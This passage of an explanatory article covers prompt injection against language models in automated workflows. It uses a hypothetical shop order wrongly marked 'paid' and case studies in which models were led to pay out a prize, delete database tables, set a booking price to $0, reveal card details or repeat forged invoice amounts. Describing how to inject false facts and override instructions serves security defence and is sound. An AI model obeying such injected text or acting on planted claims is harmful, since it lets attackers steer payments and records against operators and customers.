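# Prompt Injection in Automated Workflows: False Records, Payment Confirmations and Automated Messages

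## Prompt injection and automated workflows

Prompt injection is a security weakness in software that uses large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The organisation that deploys a model (the operator) instructs it in ordinary sentences, and an attacker can supply text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead. If the model only chats, the result may be no more than an odd reply. The risk is greater when the model is part of an automated workflow, a chain of software steps that runs without a person starting each one, because the next step acts on whatever the model produced.

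Many organisations have automated workflows in which a model picks out facts from incoming emails, invoices or chat messages, and other software then saves a record, sends a message or moves money. These changes outside the model are called side effects. The incoming material is untrusted text, meaning that someone outside the organisation could have written or altered it.

### Order 4417

In a hypothetical example, a furniture shop uses a model to read each customer email and extract an order number, an amount and a payment status. Software then updates the orders table, the shop's system of record (the database an organisation treats as the authority on a fact). If the status there is "paid", the software also emails the customer a confirmation and releases the goods from the warehouse.

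A customer has ordered a dining table for €1,240 (order 4417) but has not paid for it. The customer emails the shop to ask about Saturday delivery, quotes the order number and price, and says the bank transfer will follow next week. The software combines the shop's standing instruction with the text of the email and sends both to the model, which returns three values: 4417, €1,240 and unpaid. The entry in the orders table therefore doesn't change, no confirmation goes out, and the dining table stays in the warehouse. The shop built this workflow so that when a customer has paid and says so, the order goes through to delivery without an employee's involvement.

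### One stream of text

An employee who opened that email would know which words came from the manager and which from the customer. The model has no comparable view. Software first cuts all the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and lines them up in a single sequence. The model then computes how likely each possible token is to come next:

P(next token | instruction tokens, email tokens)

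Everything to the right of the bar, including the shop's instruction and the email, is one list, so any sentence in the email can shape the output through the same calculation as the instruction. If the email could not influence the model, the model could not extract an order number from it. The shop wants the email to affect the extracted values but not the task, and nothing in the calculation enforces that difference.

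Developers put labels, commonly called role tags, around each part of the input to show whether it comes from the operator, the user or an outside source, and they train models to give the operator's text priority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels and delimiters as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. The labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark, and the model's response to them is a tendency learned in training.

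*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used models' internal activity to measure how weak that habit can be. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from a model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. In real conversations, when user-written text was placed under the tag for outside material, the classifier still gave it an average probability of 76 to 88 percent of being user text across four models, which shows that the text's style had more influence than its tag. The four models were openly available and had roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the figures do not carry over directly to the largest commercial systems, which the study did not test.

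The same work distinguishes two ways a model might resist an attack. It might register that a passage came from outside and treat it as material to work on, whatever the wording, or it might recognise the wording from attacks in its training. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models mostly rely on recognising the wording, which would explain why a model can score almost perfectly on a standard test and still fail against a patient human attacker. This also fits OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which reports that newer models fall less often for blunt overrides and that attackers have moved to messages resembling the social engineering used on people, in the form of plausible business correspondence containing a request.

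### Direct and indirect injection

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, was supposed to translate a piece of text but instead followed a direction in the text to output something else. Willison (2022) argued that this was a security exploit and needed a name because developers were already selling products that added a customer's text to the end of a prewritten GPT-3 prompt. Within days, members of the public were getting a recruitment company's Twitter bot, which answered any post about remote work, to say things its owner had never intended.

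In those cases the attacker was a user of the application and typed straight into the system, which is called direct prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material the model will later process, such as a web page, a document, a support ticket or an email. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre makes the same distinction, and adds that the harm goes beyond bad text to real-world effects once the model has access to tools.

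Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and showed it working against Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications they had built on GPT-4. Earlier work had assumed that the person writing to the model was the attacker. That assumption failed once applications began to fetch outside material for the model to read, and an attacker could then affect other people's systems without logging in to them. The paper describes how attackers can actively deliver hostile text by email, for instance to a spam filter or a mail assistant. It lists false summaries of documents and of other people's messages among the possible effects. The furniture shop has the same problem, with a false payment status instead of a false summary.

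For some time, the danger appeared mainly in researchers' demonstrations. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) stated that the company had not yet seen significant adoption by attackers. But in October 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had found real phishing emails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

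### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. Software uses the SQL language to send commands to a database. A carelessly written program builds a command by inserting a visitor's input directly into a prewritten line. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL into a field meant for a name, the database runs the fragment as part of the command.

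Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and sends the visitor's input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison at first hoped language models could work the same way, with one slot for the instruction and another for the data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had two such slots and that injection through the data slot still worked. Four days after his first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post calling the two-slot remedy extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

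The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) turned that doubt into official advice in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect a similar fix. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model has no such separation, since there is "only ever 'next token'". Filters that look for attacks, training that favours the operator's text and markings around outside material all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and that designers should work on reducing its likelihood and impact. He adds that an organisation that cannot tolerate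 the remaining risk may have picked the wrong use for a language model.

Models keep getting better at refusing malicious instructions, but this does not really answer the NCSC's point, which concerns guarantees. A parameterised query stops every attempt equally reliably, whereas a model that resists 999 attempts in 1,000 still leaves an opening for anyone who can send the shop 1,000 emails. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human employee does, but adds that using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost. The NCSC's argument does depend on how models work at present. Researchers are looking for designs in which outside text could inform a model without being able to change its goals or permissions, and a reliable one would undercut the argument.

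### The confused deputy

David C replaces the SQL analogy with an older idea from computer security. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the software architect Norm Hardy told a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When a customer chose the billing file for the output, the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler used its own permission to carry out the request.

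A confused deputy is a program with authority that someone with less authority can steer into using it for them. The shop's workflow fits this description closely. Customers cannot write to the orders table themselves, but the workflow can, and what it writes depends on what their emails say.

Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it act with the requester's permissions instead of its own. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because nobody can rule out the confusion. The shop's instruction and the customer's email reach the model as one stream of text, so when it returns "paid", nothing attached to that word shows which of them produced it. He therefore recommends that a model processing a party's text have no more privileges than that party, a rule of thumb that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Customers may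 ask about delivery but may not mark an order as paid, so a workflow that reads their emails should not be able to mark an order as paid on the basis of those emails.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent (a model that can take actions through other software) broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Every action runs under the agent's trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

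### Instructions and planted falsehoods

A false "paid" can reach the shop's software with or without an injected instruction, and which defences can help depends on whether there was one. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two attacks by how the attacker's text affects the model's output. With an injected instruction, the output is roughly what it would have been if the operator had written the attacker's text into the task, so the model does the attacker's job instead of extracting the payment status. With agent data injection, the paper's term for the other attack, the output is roughly what it would have been if the attacker's text had come from a trusted source, such as the field in which the mail system records the sender. The model still does its proper task, but it uses false data. The paper classifies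 both as indirect prompt injection, although most research has studied only injected instructions.

More simply, the customer for order 4417 could write that the money went out yesterday. That sentence gives the model no instruction and does not pretend to come from anyone else. A model that extracts "paid" from it has reported the customer's claim, as the shop asked it to, and has not mistaken who wrote what. The fault is in the workflow, which treats the customer's claim as proof of payment.

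Defences that look for instructions will miss such an email because it contains none. OpenAI says that the more elaborate attacks it now sees are as hard to detect as a lie, often without the context needed to judge them. It compares the model to a customer-service employee who is told that a refund never arrived. Employers know that staff will sometimes believe false claims, so they use other systems to limit how much each employee can refund. The comparison fits the shop well. Even a model that read emails perfectly could not establish from them whether order 4417 is paid, because the payment is recorded in the shop's bank account.

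### Where a false "paid" takes effect

Suppose that the model does return "paid" for order 4417, whether from an injected instruction or a customer's lie.

| Step | Normal run | Run with a false "paid" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model returns its values | 4417, €1,240, unpaid | 4417, €1,240, paid |
| Software updates the orders table | The entry stays "unpaid" | The entry changes to "paid" |
| Software decides on a confirmation | No email goes out | The customer receives a genuine confirmation from the shop |
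| Software decides on the goods | The dining table stays in the warehouse | The warehouse ships a dining table worth €1,240 |

Nothing outside the model has changed before the first row. The order number exists, the amount is right and the software permits the value "paid", so the output would pass a format check. The workflow lacks a check against the shop's bank records before the orders table changes.

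After that change, the email hardly matters, because the confirmation and the release both depend on the status in the orders table. An employee who looks up the order will find a "paid" entry that the shop's own software made in the ordinary way. If somebody notices the error, they can correct the entry in seconds, but by then the customer already has the confirmation and the dining table may be on a van.

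## How model output becomes an action

A language model only produces text, so the damage from a prompt injection depends on what the surrounding software does with that text and what it checks before acting.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe the model in such systems as a mediation layer. It turns ordinary language into structured data, function arguments or database commands, which conventional software then processes. They argue that the weakness usually lies in a later component that trusts whatever the model outputs, rather than in the model itself. For example, a shop's database can safely accept any command from the shop's software if the shop's programmers wrote all the commands, but this is no longer safe once a customer's email can influence them.

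Software commonly acts on model output in four ways. It can save or send the text as written, copy values from it into fields, run a function the model requested, or execute a database query the model wrote. Many workflows combine several of these.

### Text saved or sent as written

Suppose the shop lets the model write its replies to customers. The model controls every word of the message body, while the shop's code controls the recipient, the sender's address, the footer and the time of sending. If an injected instruction makes the model write that the shop has received €1,240 for order 4417, the code passes the message to the mail server because it has nothing to compare the false sentence with. The order is still marked "unpaid" in the orders table and the dining table stays in the warehouse, but the customer now has a written confirmation of payment from the shop's real address.

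Saved model output can cause harm long after it is written. If the software stores the model's summary of each email in the customer's file, an employee who opens the file next month will probably read the summary instead of the email, with no reason to suspect that the customer influenced it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application that saves model output as a ticket, comment or report, where a script in the output runs in the browser of anyone who opens the saved item.

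Output encoding, or escaping, is the standard remedy for scripts. It converts characters that a browser would treat as code into characters that it only displays. It does not remove false sentences, which read the same after conversion. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre rates uses of model output partly by whether a person sees the text first. It considers drafting text for human review safer, and sending external messages automatically higher risk.

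### Values copied into fields

Developers can avoid free-form text by using structured output, which forces the model's output into a fixed format, such as named fields with permitted values. The shop's format has fields for the order number, the amount and the status, which must be "paid" or "unpaid". The model controls these three values, while the code controls which fields exist, which values they accept, which record they go into and what happens next. A hijacked output still reaches the record if the code copies any values that fit the format.

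Many systems enforce the format while the model is still writing. At the point where the status belongs, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and scales up the rest. If each permitted status is a single token, the chance of "paid" becomes:

P(paid, given the format) = P(paid) / (P(paid) + P(unpaid))

Suppose a vague email leads the model to give "paid" a probability of 0.3, "unpaid" 0.2, and other wordings, such as "customer says paid", the remaining 0.5. If the software allows only "paid" or "unpaid", the probability of "paid" rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6. This restriction guarantees one of the two words but rules out the most accurate answer, so the software must either record the customer's claim as fact or leave it out.

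Limiting a field to two permitted words is worthwhile because it stops a hijacked model from inserting a web link or a paragraph of false reassurance. But an attacker can still do harm if one of those words triggers a harmful action, as when "paid" causes the workflow to release the goods.

### Why a format check is not a truth check

With a false payment status, the output for order 4417 looks like this:

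`{order: 4417, amount: 1240, status: "paid"}`

The shop could test it against the rules of the format, and even against the order itself.

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The output has the three required fields | Pass |
| Order 4417 exists | Pass |
| The amount matches the price of the order | Pass |
| "Paid" is a permitted status | Pass |
| The shop's bank account has received €1,240 | Not checked |

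More rules of the same kind would not help, because the model can return exactly these three values whether or not the customer has paid. A check that uses only the output must therefore accept it in both cases or reject it in both. Accepting it lets the false confirmation through, and rejecting it makes the workflow useless to customers who have paid. Checking the orders table as well does not help, because the order has the same number, price and "unpaid" entry in both cases. The check has to use something that differs between them, which here is the bank's record of incoming payments.

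The argument applies to any field whose truth depends on something outside the email. A price can be a valid number and still be false, as when an attacker changed a booking agent's price field. The argument matters less for facts that the customer decides. If a customer asks for Saturday delivery, the email is the best evidence of which day they want. It is poor evidence of what has happened at the bank, but the shop's format treats both kinds of fact the same way.

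### Tool calls

A tool call is a model's request that surrounding software run a function with given values. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) traces the current form to 2023, when developers gained a consistent, machine-readable format for such requests. A tool call is a kind of structured output that also includes the name of the function to run. When software only copies values into fields, a programmer has decided in advance that each email leads to one update of one record. With tool calls, the model can choose which functions to request, with what values, in what order and how often.

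Suppose the shop gives its model functions for looking up an order, changing its status, emailing the customer and releasing goods from the warehouse. A hijacked model can then request the dining table's release directly, without first getting the order marked as paid. The shop's code still controls which functions exist, what they do, whose permissions they use and whether a request goes ahead. If the code runs every correctly formed request, it will run the hijacked model's request too.

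Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for phone app developers, recommends examining function calls for malicious instructions or unexpected output before any action executes. An authorization check, ordinary code that allows or refuses an action by fixed rules, can do this without using another model.

The choice of model also affects the risk. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test web application called TicketOracle, in which a model could call tools, and ran five attack scenarios against seven models. The attacks tried to make the application's server send network requests to destinations chosen by an attacker. Some models were much more susceptible than others in the same application. The researchers conclude that the vulnerability comes from the application's design, but the likelihood of a successful attack depends strongly on the model.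 For the shop, a less susceptible model would therefore lower the odds of a false release, but the release function would still accept any request that got through.

### The Freysa game

A model normally learns what a function does from a description in its input, which is text like the rest. The function is code, and no message to the model can alter it. In November 2024, an AI agent called Freysa lost its entire balance because the description it acted on did not match what the function's code did.

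Freysa was an AI agent in an online game. Players paid a fee for each message and tried to persuade it to release a cryptocurrency prize, which it could do by calling a function named approveTransfer. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reported that 195 players made 482 attempts. According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, the winner misled the model into treating approveTransfer as a function that could also authorise incoming money, and the model called it when the player offered a donation of 100 dollars. The function worked as programmed and paid out the whole balance. The Decoder gives the amount as 13.19 ether and adds that the fee for a message had risen from 10 dollars to 4,500 by the end.

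In the Freysa game, a player used a direct prompt injection in the chat to get the model to release the money through one correctly formed tool call. No check outside the model established whether the payment should go ahead. The organisers had deliberately made the prize depend on persuading the model, so Freysa is weak evidence of how often an ordinary business would lose money like this. It does show that a long run of refusals gives little protection when one mistaken call can empty the account.

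### Database queries written by the model

A model has the most control when it writes the command itself. Some applications let people ask questions about a database in ordinary language, and the model translates each question into an SQL query. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) were the first to study how attackers could exploit this setup, in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. They named the attack prompt-to-SQL injection.

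Researchers built a test website for job advertisements with a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Langchain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software. For each question, the model wrote a database query, Langchain ran it, and the model turned the result into an answer. Visitors could not access the database directly, but the chatbot's database account could read and change every table.

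With Langchain's default instructions, the model wrote whatever database query the visitor asked for. A request in plain English changed a named user's phone number in all 30 trials. Pedro and colleagues then added an instruction forbidding any query that modified data. The model refused a simple attempt to get around the rule, but a more elaborate message made it delete a whole table in every trial. The researchers knew of no way to write an instruction that would provably hold against all possible inputs.

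They also placed hostile text in a job advertisement stored in the database. When a visitor later asked about available jobs, the model wrote a correct and harmless query, so inspecting the query would not have revealed the attack. The database returned the right rows, but one contained the attacker's text, which led the chatbot to tell the visitor that there were no jobs. The attack worked every time on a chatbot limited to one query per question, and in 60 percent of trials on a version that could run several. The second version was also open to a worse attack, in which a visitor's innocent question led the model to replace another user's email address with the attacker's. This could give the attacker control of that user's account.

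Pedro and colleagues tried their attacks on six other models and reproduced most of them. They could not reproduce the email replacement on GPT-4. Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 changed the address but left signs of the attack in their answers. These models are several generations old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current products.

Database permissions remain important whichever model writes the query, because an account that can only read cannot change a phone number. Besides tighter permissions, the researchers proposed rewriting queries before running them, using a second model as a check, and loading the necessary data into the prompt beforehand. They found these four defences effective in a trial application, but acknowledged that more work was needed to make them sound and automatic. Read-only permission alone would not have prevented the false answer about jobs,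 since that query only read data.

If the shop's model wrote its own queries and its account had permission to update the orders table, a false "paid" would reach the database as a valid command. Parameterised queries reliably prevent ordinary SQL injection, but they work only when a programmer writes the command and the model supplies just a value. Even then, they ensure only that the database stores "paid" as data, whether or not it is true.

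### OWASP's two categories

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of the ten main security risks in applications that use language models. Two entries in the 2025 edition cover how model output becomes an action.

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers applications that pass model output to other components without sufficient validation or cleaning. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so passing it on unchecked is similar to giving that person indirect access to those components. Examples include output that a server runs as a system command, generated SQL that a database executes without parameters, and text that goes into an email template without escaping. The remedies are to encode the output for its destination, use parameterised queries, and treat the model like any other user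 whose input needs checking.

Excessive Agency is about how much the system can do. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever caused the model to go wrong. It names three root causes:

- **Excessive functionality:** the model can reach functions that its task does not need.
- **Excessive permissions:** a function that only has to read data connects through an account that can also change or delete it.
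- **Excessive autonomy:** a high-impact action goes ahead without independent verification or approval.

OWASP illustrates all three with an assistant that summarises a person's email. The developer has chosen a plugin that can send messages as well as read them, and a hostile email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Any one of three measures would have prevented this: a plugin that could only read messages, a read-only login to the mail service, or a rule that the user must press "send". OWASP also recommends that the systems receiving a request, not the model, decide whether to allow it. It lists logging and rate limits on actions separately, as measures that reduce the damage but don't prevent it.

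### Where a well-formed false statement fits

OWASP's Improper Output Handling category does not obviously cover the false "paid" for order 4417. The output contains no code, so encoding leaves it unchanged and a parameterised query stores it as usual. OWASP also distinguishes the category from overreliance, its term for depending too much on the accuracy of a model's output.

The advice to treat the model like any other user could be read more broadly. If the shop's website had a form that let customers mark their own orders as paid, a competent tester would report it as a flaw. By the same standard, the model would not be allowed to mark an order as paid, even if its output was correctly formatted. But OWASP's examples and remedies are mostly about output that another program might execute or display as code. A developer could follow them carefully and still build a workflow that ships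 the dining table without payment.

Excessive Agency fits better, because it applies regardless of why the output is wrong, and so covers a customer's lie as well as an injected instruction. But OWASP measures excessive functions and permissions against what the system needs for its intended operation. The shop intended the workflow to mark orders as paid, which requires both the function and the permission, so neither is excessive by this measure, although the intention was a mistake. Excessive autonomy does apply, since goods worth €1,240 leave the warehouse without independent verification. However, the shop would have to recognise the status change as a high-impact action, and changing one word in a table can easily look like routine bookkeeping.

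The false statement itself fits better under OWASP's separate entry, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*. Invicti, a web security company, says the 2025 version mostly concerns users who trust fluent output too much, which would leave out a workflow whose output no user reads. OWASP widened the entry in its August 2026 edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that misinformation now includes incorrect or misleading output credible enough to influence an automated workflow or an agent's action, as well as a human decision.

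The rankings also changed, with Excessive Agency rising from sixth place to third and Misinformation from ninth to seventh. SC Media lists Improper Output Handling in tenth. For this edition, OWASP compared the votes of security practitioners with records of thousands of real incidents. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says the two agree most clearly on Excessive Agency. According to Invicti, they disagree most on Misinformation. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident records. OWASP's explanation is that mistakes no longer stay in a chat window, because when other software acts on a model's wrong answer, the software's action is wrong too.

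Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams' efforts to stop it, which keep successful attacks out of public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had rarely tried. An incident can also be recorded as misinformation when nobody traces the false record back to a hostile email, so the counts don't show how much of the problem comes from attackers.

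Even the broader definition of misinformation fits awkwardly when the customer has lied. The model may have reported the email accurately, and the error arises when the software treats the customer's claim as the shop's own knowledge. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre addresses this more directly in its guidance on overreliance, advising against systems that let model responses automatically trigger changes, emails or payments without checks. Its separate guidance on output handling describes overreliance as people trusting that output is accurate, so a developer looking for technical controls could easily miss the advice that best fits order 4417.

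To counter misinformation, OWASP recommends relying on authoritative, current sources and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, having the model verify claims before it acts. For a payment, the authoritative source is the bank record. If the model reads that record together with the customer's email and then returns a status, the email can still influence the answer. Ordinary code avoids this because it can compare the order with the bank record without reading the email.

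## False entries in databases and records

Once software saves a model's answer, people and programs treat it as a fact. The email about order 4417 had a sender, a date and the customer's own wording, any of which might have made an employee doubtful. The orders table keeps only the word "paid", the same entry it has for orders whose money has reached the bank, so nobody can tell from the table whether the money for order 4417 arrived.

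The database record also omits the model's uncertainty. In the earlier example, the model assigned "paid" a probability of only 0.6 based on the vague email, but the orders table has no column for that probability.

Relying on the saved status is usually sensible. If 998 of every 1,000 "paid" entries are correct, an employee would have to spend days rereading 1,000 emails to find the two errors. The shop's software runs the next step whenever the field contains "paid", without comparing the risk of an error with the effort of checking.

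### Order 4417 after the false entry

Suppose the customer's email changes order 4417 to "paid". The warehouse ships the dining table the next day, and the stock software lowers its count from three to two. If the shop restocks whenever it has fewer than three tables, the software also orders a replacement from the manufacturer.

In the accounts, the customer had owed €1,240. The accounting software now cancels the debt and adds the same amount to the money received:

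Change in assets = €1,240 (bank) − €1,240 (owed by customers) = €0

The books still balance, so checking that the totals agree would not reveal the error. Reconciliation, which compares the shop's records with the bank's, would reveal the missing money, but it might not happen for weeks. Meanwhile, the software that sends payment reminders looks for orders marked "unpaid", so the false entry causes it to skip order 4417 and no reminder is sent.

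Three weeks later, the customer calls about a scratched table leg. The customer service employee finds an order marked "paid", a payment confirmation and a delivery note. All three suggest that the customer paid, but they all result from the same email. If the employee agrees to take the table back, the shop may refund €1,240 that it never received.

If the shop also used a second model to answer customers' questions, that model would read "paid" in the shop's own database and repeat it. A filter checking the second model's input for hostile text would find none, because only the word "paid" remains from the email.

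| Record | Entry after the false "paid" | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders table | Paid | No |
| Stock count | Two dining tables | Yes |
| Money owed by the customer | €0 | No |
| Money received | €1,240 | No |
| Delivery note | Dining table delivered | Yes |

Changing the status back to "unpaid" corrects only the first row. Unless the accounting software reverses its own entries, an employee also has to reinstate the debt and remove the receipt. The stock count must stay the same because the dining table did leave the warehouse.

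### A trip for $0

The shop's workflow was meant to set the payment status, but a travel-booking agent tested by the security company Tenable changed a field that customers were never supposed to affect. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes the agent, which the company's researchers built in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool that lets employees create agents without writing code.

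The agent served customers without human involvement. It could create, look up and edit bookings, and it had a price list for extras such as a spa day. The researchers stored the bookings in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and lists, and filled them with invented names and card numbers. They also gave the agent instructions restricting its behavior.

At first the agent would not reveal which functions it had. The researchers rephrased the request as a known type of prompt injection, and the agent listed them all. They then asked for bookings 23 to 25. They expected the lookup function they had chosen to return one booking at a time, but the agent ran it repeatedly and returned all three, including the card details. A plain request was enough because no check restricted access to a booking to the customer who had made it.

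The researchers had included the edit function so that customers could change their travel dates or the number of guests, but it also had permission to change the price. By typing another injection into the chat, they got the agent to change a trip's price from $1,000 to $0.

The system lacked a rule, outside the model, limiting which fields a customer's request could change. Ordinary code could have allowed edits to the dates and the number of guests and refused any edit to the price. It could also have calculated the price from the company's own rates each time and rejected any booking with a different price. Tenable recommends limiting an agent's write access to specific fields, even if the organisation has to split up its data to do so.

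This is a clearer case of OWASP's excessive permissions than order 4417, because the agent's task never required it to set prices. A rule about fields would help only after the shop had decided that an email should not determine the payment status.

Tenable built the agent it attacked, so the test can't show how many real agents have the same flaw. But the mistake is easy to make. An employee who gives an agent permission to "edit a booking" is probably thinking of dates and may not notice that the price is part of the same record.

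### A fake message in an email thread

An attacker can also raise the amount a company appears to owe. Forcepoint, another security company, tested this in 2026 with a model that summarised emails about a supplier's invoice.

*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes the first test, published in August, in which Gibney connected Outlook to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. One version of an email was clean, and the other contained hidden text with a false amount, a false date and an instruction to the model. The summariser processed each version ten times. All ten summaries of the altered email gave the false amount of €46,200 and the false date, and left out the correct deadline and the name of a person in the real message. None mentioned that the email contained two conflicting accounts.

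The altered email combined hidden text with an instruction, so Gibney could not tell whether either would have worked alone. Forcepoint separated them in a follow-up test, which Ahmed (2026) reported on 28 September in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*. The body of the test email contained what looked like a second message in the same thread.

*AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*, a Japanese report by 三村 (2026), gives the fullest figures. The original email mentioned a supplier review on 24 August and an unpaid invoice for €8,650. The fake second message changed the date to 3 September and the amount to €46,200. The researchers presented the fake message in three ways, one in plain view, and tried each with and without an explicit instruction to the model. They tested each of the six resulting emails ten times.

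All 60 summaries contained the false amount and date, including those from the ten runs in which the fake message was fully visible and gave the model no instruction. Adding an instruction made the summaries worse, because in all three versions that had one, they also left out the four correct facts the researchers were looking for.

This planted falsehood closely matches what Choi and colleagues call agent data injection, because the model treated part of one email as a separate, later message. An employee might make the same mistake, but the mail system has a record of which messages actually arrived. In the August set-up, the software merged the email's headers and body into a single string before passing it to the model, and nothing compared the summary with the mail system's record or the amount with the supplier's account. Gibney advises checking a model's output against the actual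 source. For a forged thread, that source would have to be the list of messages received, since the email itself contains the false amount.

The result of 60 out of 60 is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. The ten runs of each email were therefore nearly the same run repeated, so the test resembles six observations more than 60. The researchers also used a single mail program and deliberately left out safeguards. The test shows that a visible falsehood can be enough to get past an email assistant, but not how often this would happen with a commercial one.

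Criminals already use fake email threads to deceive people. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails in which the sender posed as the chief executive of each target company and asked its accounts department for a payment of nearly $50,000. To make the request convincing, the sender included a fake invoice and a fake forwarded conversation between the chief executive and the software company ServiceNow. The emails were aimed at employees, not models. But if a model summarises an accounts department's incoming email, it reads the fake conversation before the employee does. If the summary kept the amount but left out an odd sender address, the employee would have less reason to be suspicious.

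### False compliance documents

Some records pass from one company to another. A manufacturer might use a supplier's safety data sheet to write its own hazard summary, which customers rely on without seeing the supplier's document. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested what happens when a model writes such documents from material containing an injection.

The researchers chose six tasks:

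- converting a product datasheet into a standard digital format
- summarising chemical hazards from a supplier's safety data sheet
- writing maintenance orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes
- extracting the details of suppliers' quotes
- writing quality-control reports from inspectors' notes
- classifying goods for customs

The researchers had models write sample source documents, corrected these by hand, and gave them to five models with a required output format. The injected text was in the source document in some trials and at the end of the prompt in others. To count successes, the researchers searched each output for signs of the injection, such as a particular false value.

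The attack succeeded in 1,953 of the 3,000 trials that contained an injection, a success rate of 65.1 percent. The rate depended strongly on the attack's goal.

| Aim of the injected text | Lowest and highest success rates among the six tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Replace true information with false | 74% to 97% |
| Make the output break the required format | 61% to 71% |
| Disclose information that should stay out | 61% to 71% |
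| Leave out required information | 27% to 78% |
| Override part of the instructions | 36% to 58% |

Falsification was the most successful type of injection in every task. Watson and colleagues suggest that this is because it looks more like a normal request. An attacker using an override asks the model to abandon its instructions, whereas one using falsification only tells it that a detail is wrong and needs changing, as people often do when making genuine corrections. Format checks are also least able to catch falsification, since a false hazard class or price can be in the correct field.

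The overall rate of 65.1 percent depends heavily on the choice of models. Attacks on three small, openly available models with seven or eight billion parameters succeeded 86 percent of the time on average. The rate was 55.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, and 10.7 percent for a Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic. An organisation using a current commercial model can therefore expect attacks to succeed far less often than the overall rate.

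The Claude model was still vulnerable to false information. Falsification succeeded in 45 percent of trials with it and in every trial with GPT-4o. Overrides never succeeded against the Claude model, and attempts to make it break the format, disclose information or leave something out succeeded at most 5 percent of the time. Its better resistance to suspicious instructions evidently gave it much less protection against plausible corrections.

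Injections in the source document succeeded 57.0 percent of the time, compared with 73.2 percent for those at the end of the prompt. The lower figure is more relevant to a company that processes suppliers' documents, because a supplier can write the document but normally can't add text to the company's prompt.

Two of the Claude model's outputs show what can happen when it notices an attack. In a procurement task, the injected text was meant to reduce a quoted price to one cent. The model kept the real total of $11,040 and reported the attempt in the compliance notes field. In another output, it warned that a document contained a confidential reference number but repeated it in the warning, so software that forwarded the warning would have disclosed the number.

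Watson and colleagues recommend comparing the source document with other sources of truth, so that an error does not compound as the output passes through further systems. This works only if the other source is independent. If a supplier's false datasheet has already been copied into a product database, the two will match even though both are wrong. The study did not test this remedy. It also did not measure whether the models' outputs were correct without an injection, so its results do not show how many false entries the models would have produced on their own.

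### Stored injection

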